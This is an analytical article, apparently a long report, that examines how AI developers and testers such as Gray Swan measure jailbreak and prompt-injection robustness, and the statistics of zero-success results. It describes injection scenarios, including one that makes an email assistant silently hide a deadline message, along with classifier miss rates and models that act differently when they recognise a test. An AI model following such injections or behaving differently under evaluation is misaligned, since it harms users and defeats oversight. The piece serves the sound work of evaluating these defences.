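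The average can also hide weak spots. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 in more than 95% of cases. OpenAI puts the attack's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%", which is a large improvement, but the rate could still be far above 0.05%.

The third row is the hardest test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for the evaluation. It also held back one dataset from each broad area and all agentic coding tasks. Wallace and colleagues note that mislabelled or ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so not every failure here is real. In the last row, for example, the judge recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person who checked it found that the judge was wrong. When a rate is close to zero, one such mistake can determine whether a company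 reports zero.

OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use it for attacks, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning these tests. The Astra figures are easier to trust because OpenAI has more recently used attackers that played no part in training, as well as Gray Swan's attacks.

### Google's relative scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model older than the current Gemini 4, gives results of internal safety tests that the company describes as automated, not as red teaming. It gives each score as a percentage-point change from an earlier model and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and safety policies.

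Readers learn very little from a change in violation rate without the starting level. A two-percentage-point drop could be from 3% to 1%, a reduction of two-thirds, or from 40% to 38%, which would hardly matter.

Google DeepMind covers severe risks in a separate safety report. Its *Frontier Safety* page directs readers there for full results and describes the model cards as summaries. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on such risks), the team first identifies scenarios in which the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team calls its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain" and uses them to set priorities.

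According to VentureBeat, Google's framework report covers red teaming in several areas of dangerous capability but not prompt injection, and Google claims increased resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 launch materials without giving a rate. Google does name outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

### Meta's tests of its rivals

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, contains some of the missing Gemini figures. It covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant and gives results for three competitors on many of the same tests. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. In the last two rows the attacker gets one attempt.

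| Test | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General jailbreaks, adaptive attacker | 44.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 | 37.6 |
| Cyber misuse | 9.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| FORTRESS, an outside jailbreak benchmark | 20.3 | 13.0 | 29.8 | 14.8 |
| AgentDojo, prompt injection | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ART, prompt injection | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta's own model, Muse Spark, comes last by a wide margin in both prompt injection tests. Because Meta published that result, the table is more credible than one in which the publisher wins everything. However, Meta tested Muse Spark without the product's safeguards, and it notes elsewhere in the report that it could reach closed models only through interfaces with their makers' defences in place. If that applies here too, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Muse Spark.

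Muse Spark's best result is on cyber misuse, where attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time. It also wrongly refused 11.0% of legitimate cybersecurity requests, the highest rate of the four models. Greater caution can't fully explain the low attack success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused nearly as many legitimate requests (10.5%) and attackers succeeded against it 31.7% of the time.

Meta gives some rates for both the model and the finished assistant. The assistant's safeguards lowered the cyber misuse rate only slightly, from 9.0% to 8.2%. An appendix contains confidence intervals. Meta's summary is vaguer about outside human testing, saying that an external team found "a handful" of valid jailbreaks and that Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch. Meta also describes the agent tests as a baseline for future products, since attackers could not yet carry out most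 of the tested plans through Meta AI.

Meta also partly measured how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, which cheema found largely missing from Anthropic's card. Apollo Research told Meta that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then looked at 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

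Meta has said that its safety reports will describe where its evaluations fell short. It has continued the series with the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026.

### How VentureBeat's comparisons hold up

VentureBeat compared the developers' prompt injection disclosures twice in 2026. The later article, published after Anthropic released its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, concluded that no two of the four large American developers measured the same thing and that only Anthropic had given buyers solid figures. The developers do lack a common standard, but several of the article's details don't match the documents.

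Meta's Muse Spark report was already a month old when the VentureBeat article stated that Meta had published no card for a closed model. The article credited Meta with a test of LlamaFirewall, a separate set of guardrails that cut attack success on AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. It also stated that Anthropic's competitors had never provided a number to compare with Anthropic's. That may be true for browser agents, which the claim was about, but Meta had run models from all four companies on ART, which VentureBeat's own table lists among the benchmarks in Anthropic's card.

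VentureBeat's entry for OpenAI was accurate when it appeared but is now out of date. The GPT-5.5 card had one prompt injection result, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. The robustness score fell from 0.998 to 0.963, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. VentureBeat correctly noted that OpenAI did not present this as a regression. In September OpenAI retired the connectors test because it said recent models had saturated it. The new card had Gray Swan's results for coding, tool use and computer use over up to 15 attempts.

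The earlier article's table also has a smaller error. It lists more than 400 outside testers for GPT-5.2, but the article's text correctly attributes them to the original GPT-5.

VentureBeat's practical advice is more reliable than its table. VentureBeat advises buyers to find out which configuration a rate describes, because Anthropic's 0.5% rate for browser attacks on Opus 4.8 applied to Anthropic's own products with all safeguards on. Without those safeguards, which companies that build on the bare model don't get, the rate was 31.5%.

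### Chinese developers

The evidence on Chinese developers is less complete. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "None" for biological and chemical tests of DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus. In November the institute added Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to the comparison. These entries are more than a year old, and they cover what a model can do rather than how well it resists attack.

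DeepSeek published more about R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. The supplement includes a jailbreak test and a set of more than 9,000 safety questions in 50 languages, compared with the seven languages Anthropic lists. Because it came out eight months after the model, it was mostly too late to inform companies' decisions to adopt R1, unlike a system card published on release day.

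Outsiders can fill part of the gap, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released models that anyone can download. Meta chose DeepSeek V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to compare with its Muse Spark in a social engineering test, since closed models refused too many requests. Muse Spark scored 57.3, Kimi K2.5 54.0, Qwen3 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 41.2, where a higher score means the model is better at manipulating people. For a downloadable model, a test without safeguards is the right one to look at first, because whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to add.

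### Microsoft, and the choice between cases and counts

In Microsoft's 2025 paper on red-teaming more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues present eight lessons and five case studies but no overall success rate. They tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English seemed to carry over to the other three languages, but they give no rates by language.

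There are good reasons to report this way. An average across 100 products as different as a chatbot and an image generator would mean almost nothing. Case studies can also describe failures that nobody had thought to count, such as Microsoft's chained attack on a complete application. A percentage looks like a fixed property of a model even when it depends mostly on the attacker, as it did for Claude Opus 5 when Gray Swan improved Shade.

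Publishers choose which case studies to release, so a reader can't tell whether a failure happens once in ten tries or once in ten thousand, or whether the next version is any better. OpenAI had earlier results to compare with, so it noticed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak. Counts also let outsiders dispute a company's interpretation, as VentureBeat did over the connectors score.

Whether case studies or rates are better evidence depends on the claim. Microsoft mostly claims that a weakness exists, and one case is enough to show that. Showing that a new model resists attacks better than the old one requires rates for both models on the same test. Google claims "increased resistance" but provides neither the rates readers would need to check it nor the detail of a case study.

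## Public attack contests and the benchmark built from one

A fair comparison of several developers' models requires trying the same attacks on all of them. Gray Swan does this through public contests with anonymised models and prize money, and later uses the successful attacks to score newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Anthropic proposed and Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

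### What contestants had to do

In all, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The results by model cover 37 of the 41 scenarios because the first four were a pilot.

Each scenario starts partway through a task. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the contestant writes part of a marketing message that the assistant is about to read. The goal is to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read, so that the user misses it. The assistant's final reply must also give the user no hint that anything went wrong. In most scenarios a program checks the action and a language model scores the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, each with a pass mark of 7.

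The rule about hiding has a large effect on the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the check in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, has a published rate of 0.5%. Its reply passed in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's under the contest's rule, but about eight times Claude's if any harmful action counts.

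Contestants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for and got immediate feedback, and Gray Swan had asked developers to turn off their filters. But the agent took only one turn, so contestants could not build up an attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, which seems right for the models alone.

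Contestants could also see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and the overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of those submitted. The published rates use all attempts, so a successful attack that the contestant never submitted counts as a failure. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

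Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the ranking. But of the 464 participants, the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the total overstates how broad the contest was.

### A larger contest a year earlier

Gray Swan's contest in March and April 2025 was much bigger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports its results.

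| | 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks allowed | direct and indirect | indirect, and hidden from the user |

Successes made up about 3.4% of attempts in 2025, close to the 3.2% in the later contest. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, and 27.1% for indirect injections, but they divide by user sessions, which could apparently contain several attempts each. Much of the gap between the 27.1% and the later 3.2% could come from the different denominator and the new rule about hiding, rather than from better security.

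The 2025 prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, as well as speed and being first. Paying for the number of successes gives contestants a good reason to reuse attacks that have already worked.

### What Gray Swan released

Gray Swan published the software for the later contest's scenarios but left out the attack texts. It released 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen after checking that none of them worked on the closed models. Developers who took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American institutes received everything. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

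This is a sensible way to avoid giving criminals working attacks. However, the 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successes and, by design, the least useful for checking a claim about Claude or GPT. Because the rest are shared with developers, a participating company could also train its next model on them, giving it an advantage over companies outside the contest.

### From contest to benchmark

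The attack success rate in a contest depends on who took part and how hard they tried. To build a repeatable test, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates and took up to nine successful attacks for each model-scenario pair. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks against all the models.

The rates rose because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Opus 4.5's rate went from 0.5% to 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 8.5% to 45%. The ranking also changed, and Qwen3 VL became the weakest model, at 53%.

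Scores on the benchmark depend heavily on which models the attacks originally beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had originally beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. A benchmark with a larger share of attacks that had beaten strong models would have given every model a worse score.

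A model's attack success rate also depends on whether the model was a target in the contest. Contestants revise an attack until it works on the model they are attacking, so the benchmark contains attacks fitted to each target and none fitted to models released later. For example, Opus 4.5's 2.5% rate represents about 67 successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they came from, at least half succeeded for the Claude models, so at least 22 of the 67 probably came from the 44 attacks that were developed against Opus 4.5. Without those 44, its rate would have been about 1.7% or lower.

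Another Gray Swan benchmark produced a different rate for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Gray Swan's tests have therefore produced single-attempt rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.7% for the same model.

Benchmarks built from attack contests can become less useful as models improve. Gray Swan turned the 2025 contest into the ART benchmark, a set of 4,700 attacks. At the time, a single attempt broke most models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts broke most models in nearly all of them. In Meta's 2026 comparison, single attempts almost never broke Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had retired ART by July because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases, so the scores no longer showed differences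 between them.

### Why Opus 5's score more than doubled

Anthropic replaced ART with Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which builds on the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues but uses new scenarios. Gray Swan removes duplicates from the contestants' attacks, keeps those that work on many models, and reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The attempts come from a fixed collection, so the attacker, unlike Shade, can't adapt after a failure.

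Claude Opus 5 appears in Anthropic's July and September cards with quite different scores.

| Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Classifiers that can pass a request to an older model | off | on |
| Injection detectors | off | off |
| Success within 1 attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

In September the rate within 10 attempts was 3.6%. (The 37 scenarios are not the 37 in the contest results; the matching number is a coincidence.)

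The test's collection of attacks grew, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, which introduced the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither card separates the effects of these two changes, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% within 15 attempts in July, so sending it some of the requests should have raised Opus 5's score. But Opus 4.8 would have had to handle about four-fifths of the requests to raise the score from 2.0% to 4.8%, assuming it performed as it had in July. Older models handled only 23% of Fable 5.1's requests on this benchmark, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The fallback could still have had a larger effect than this estimate implies if it mostly affected scenarios where Opus 4.8 is weak.

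Other models' scores also suggest that the new attacks are the main cause. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% in July, and Fable 5, the same underlying model, scored 6.5% in September, a 2.5-fold rise that almost matches Opus 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no Claude model to fall back on, also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in Gray Swan's September test for OpenAI. That test used almost the same number of attacks as Anthropic's, though the two sets may not be identical.

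Nine extra scenarios are enough to cause such a rise. If the original 28 still gave 2.0% and every scenario counted equally, the new ones would need an average of

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 ≈ 13.5%

to produce the September score. The mix of tasks could easily do this. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use, so adding a few more computer-use scenarios would worsen its overall score without any change in the model.

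Anthropic also changed which models it reports. In July it included Gemini 3.1 Pro with a warning that the model had been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. In September it left out all such models. That made the comparison fairer and allowed Gray Swan to use about 670 previously excluded attacks. It also means that the chart favours new models over the ones contestants attacked, and a low score there is not a forecast of how a model would do in the next contest.

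Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% within 15 attempts comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, about four runs per attack. Opus 5's rate of 0.4% within one attempt would mean nearly 30 successes in the same number of runs. The difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance, although a handful of new attacks that worked on Fable 5.1 could multiply its rate.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

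Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove much repetition. Gray Swan's method compares a digital fingerprint of each text, so it keeps two attacks that differ by a single letter. The benchmark built from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe includes 63 nearly identical attacks based on one person's template. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The five largest groups like this contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the benchmark.

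That 4% counts only close copies that spread across at least three scenarios. Attacks with different wording can still rely on the same technique. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts by technique. The resulting list had 27 techniques, and an average attempt combined about four of them. They noted that some contestants may have used one technique repeatedly, but they saw no right way to correct for this and left the data unchanged.

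The repetition makes the published margins of error too narrow. For tool-using agents, the contest's success rate is 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow, but attempts from a few dozen very active people who reuse their best ideas have a much smaller effective sample size.

Automated attackers can repeat themselves even more. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training material for a defence. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar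 attacks.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest failure rate across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. Three further comparisons used a different training method, a different model or both, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in two of them.

The "three of four" result is weaker than it sounds. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks and that the gap in the first comparison is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons the gap is one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks improve a defence, but it can't establish that they weaken it.

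The evidence of repetition is more direct. Both programs get a bonus for variety, but the bonus depends on wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues measured technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and software turns the description into a list of numbers, x. The researchers then find a small dictionary of basic techniques, D, such that

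x ≈ Dγ

where γ is a list of weights, most of them zero. Each attack is thus a mixture of a few techniques. Finally, a language model grades how fully the dictionary explains attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a program kept finding useful new techniques, this score would rise as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on the Qwen model, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards a successful attack more when the existing dictionary explains it poorly, and it reached about 0.60. Agents trained with PIPETTE failed on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even when attackers had around 250 tries at each. But PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns to defend itself, so this result can't be attributed to greater variety alone.

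A company that advertises thousands of successful attacks could state how many techniques they cover, as Dziemian and colleagues did for their contest. The count would be approximate, since language models do most of the sorting and another team might sort the same attempts into 15 techniques or 50. It would still help a buyer see that PISmith's 7,132 attacks are not all different.

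## How many probes a claim needs: the case of a zero result

The variety of attacks matters most when none of them works. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a zero result for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces repeated requests for the user's approval with a classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's own environment. Injection detectors also scan whatever the agent reads.

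Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The 720 attempts are evidently per model, since attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode succeeded 5.83% of the time, which matches 42 of 720.

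### From no successes to an upper bound

Suppose every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. After n failures, a tester can look for the highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 720 attempts the bound is 0.42%, or about one attempt in 240. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would turn up at least one success. (A two-sided 95% interval, which testers also use, raises the bound to 0.51%.)

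The true rate may be far below this upper bound. If it were 0.05%, or even a hundredth of that, 720 attempts would probably have produced a zero result.

Drug safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. Both questions apply to red teaming, though the one about numbers is harder to answer than it seems.

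### Ten runs of the same scenario

The 0.42% bound assumes that all 720 attempts are independent, but each scenario was run ten times. If a scenario's ten runs always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 72 and the bound would be 4.1%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same scenario agree. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and at ρ = 1 they always agree. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the 720 attempts are worth 720 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 131.

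| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because every attempt has the same result, but a similar test with some successes gives some idea of its value. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports on browser attacks in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. ρ was somewhere between 0.35 and 0.85, depending on how the successes were divided among those scenarios. On Sonnet 5, about 12 attempts succeeded in 9 scenarios, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.1 or less. The same test can therefore have very different effective sample sizes for two models, and a ρ of 0.5 is only a plausible middle value.

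Kaur points out that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the bound is an approximation. The more careful method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own success rate. At ρ = 0.5, that model lowers the bound from 2.3% to about 1.4%.

Another option is to count scenarios instead of runs, which avoids ρ altogether. None of the 72 scenarios broke within ten attempts, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 4.1% of similar scenarios would break within ten attempts. This bound holds however closely the ten runs of each scenario agree, but it requires the scenarios to be independent. If several share an attack template, there are effectively fewer than 72 independent scenarios, and the bound should be higher.

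More runs can't make up for having too few scenarios. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, never succeeded against the model in a computer-use test with 200 attempts per scenario. The published percentages fit 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic states in later cards, so the zero covers 2,800 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate, but counting each scenario as one trial gives 19%. When Anthropic turned the model's thinking off, Shade succeeded in 4 of the 14 scenarios, or 29%.

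### How much of the zero is due to auto mode

Trajectory Labs also attacked the Claude models without auto mode or any other added safeguard. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. Even if auto mode made no difference, another 2,160 attempts at that rate would produce no successes about 13% of the time, and more often if successes cluster. The test is decent evidence that these models resist these attacks, but weak evidence on whether auto mode helps, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

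The attacks do work on other models. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) without its safeguards and in 5.83% (42 of 720) with them. Each scenario had only ten attempts, so the 42 successes came from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, two equally robust products would show a gap of five broken scenarios to none about 3% of the time by chance. If they came from 20, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Anthropic doesn't report how many scenarios the successes came from. It notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its safeguard.

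The browser test is much better evidence for auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and broke 71 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, they broke none. Attacks on Opus 5 broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and none with auto mode. Anthropic designed and ran this test, but clustering could not plausibly explain a fall from 71 to zero.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* emphasizes that zero but notes that it holds only with auto mode on. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent and 2.3% if only the 129 scenarios count. The older Claude Opus 4.8, also with auto mode on, let one attack through in 1,290 attempts, for an upper bound of 0.37%. The evidence for the two models is therefore nearly the same, although the headline names only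 Opus 5.

Other tests of auto mode found many misses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier failed to block 11% of these commands, and the testers missed 86%. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% even after improvements. These rates are compatible with zero successful attacks on the whole system, because the model has to follow an injection before the classifier has a bad action to check. If the model followed 0.09% of injections and the classifier independently missed 11% of the resulting actions, about one attack in 10,000 would succeed. Showing that the rate is that low would take around 30,000 independent attempts.

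### Sample sizes for different claims

The same formula can be solved for n before a test begins. To keep the chance of missing a failure rate p below 5%, a tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

independent probes. For a 1% failure rate that comes to 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. Kaur published a table of such figures in July 2026, as part of an argument that safety benchmarks support some claims well and others hardly at all.

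| Claim | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test had less than a 5% chance of missing this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A zero result favours half this rate over the full rate by ten to one | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The test had an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half this rate | 3,679 per model | about 37,000 per model | about 371,000 per model |

The middle row compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% with the hypothesis that it is 0.5%. The probability of a clean result on n probes is 0.99^n at the first rate and 0.995^n at the second. A clean result on 458 probes is ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

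Comparing two models is the most expensive of the three, because chance affects both results. The standard formula for rates p₁ and p₂ is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in which 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Going from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 probes for each model, or 4,670 if the tester wants to detect changes in either direction. Kaur doesn't give the last two figures in the bottom row, but they follow from the same formula. The rest of the table holds up when recalculated.

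Kaur calls this mathematics elementary and traces the bound for zero results to a 1983 medical paper. Kaur's contribution is to apply it to AI tests. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them have the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. None has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, has 520 prompts and would detect that fall less than a quarter of the time.

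Auto mode's 720 attempts are more than twice the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, provided the attempts are independent. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the sample is far too small, because a 1% failure rate would produce zero failures almost half the time.

Rarer harms need proportionally more probes, so testing for a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000. Kaur assumes that a tester can afford at most 100,000 probes and argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms too rare to test within that limit. But the limit depends on budgets, and automated attackers have made probes cheap. The harder problem is finding 300,000 probes that really differ from each other.

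Kaur also claims, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, it carries 1.4 times as much information. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results suggest that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is reassuring and none is more so. For harms with failure rates well below 0.1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides almost no evidence of safety, while one failure is real evidence of danger.

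### Choosing what to count

Every figure above depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found that in four cases its response was worse than a standard refusal. Gizmodo reported the result in those terms. But Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

The failure rate by prompt is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate by answer is unknown. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts worked in about half its answers, which narrows the range only slightly.

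Kaur considers the share of answers that are harmful more relevant to deployment, since users receive answers. That is right for someone who asks once, but the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer within five tries better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker. Anthropic could have given readers both measures by also publishing the number of harmful answers.

Trials are easier to miscount in campaigns, and the error makes the published result look stronger than it is. Suppose an expert spends a day on a campaign of 100 probes and the model resists them all. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The probes aren't independent, because a bad idea in the morning can shape everything the expert tries in the afternoon. A second trial requires a different person, or at least a new automated attacker with no information from the first campaign.

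None of the 6,700 prompts 10a Labs sent to Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3/6,700, or 0.045%. If they belonged to 20 campaigns, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed would be 14%. The actual number of campaigns is unknown, so no valid bound can be calculated.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the attacker is good at telling unsafe models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team can't break a model, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold, because the team fails against 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe responses to shift the odds as far, if it had to distinguish a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts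 from one that fails on 0.05%.

By the same reasoning, a strong attacker's failure can be weak evidence that a model is safe. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five separate failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign by the other team. These rates are hypothetical. To measure real ones, a developer would need to have the team attack a model with a known weakness and one known to be sound, then publish its success rate against each.

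### Success within many attempts

For an attacker who can try k times, with the same independent chance p each time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attacks on auto mode succeeded at the 0.42% ceiling, an attacker who made 200 such attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The 720 failures therefore don't rule out that a patient attacker would get through more often than not.

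However, a comparison with the Opus 4.5 rates that The Decoder reported from Gray Swan's ART benchmark shows that the formula tends to overstate the danger.

| Attempts | Measured | Every attempt has a 4.7% chance | 63% of scenarios have a 7.5% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100. Successes cluster in the easy scenarios here too. Those break early, and further attempts add little on the scenarios that rarely or never break. The last column shows that even a crude version of this explanation fits all three figures. Shade's coding attacks on the same model follow the same pattern. A single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, so the formula gives a 45% chance of success within 200 attempts, but Anthropic reports 10%.

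Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this with data from repeated jailbreaks of several models on 159 harmful prompts. They found that the formula works well for each prompt taken alone. The average over all prompts rises more slowly because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success and hold it down. When there are enough such prompts, the average success rate S follows a power law:

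−log S ≈ a × k^(−b)

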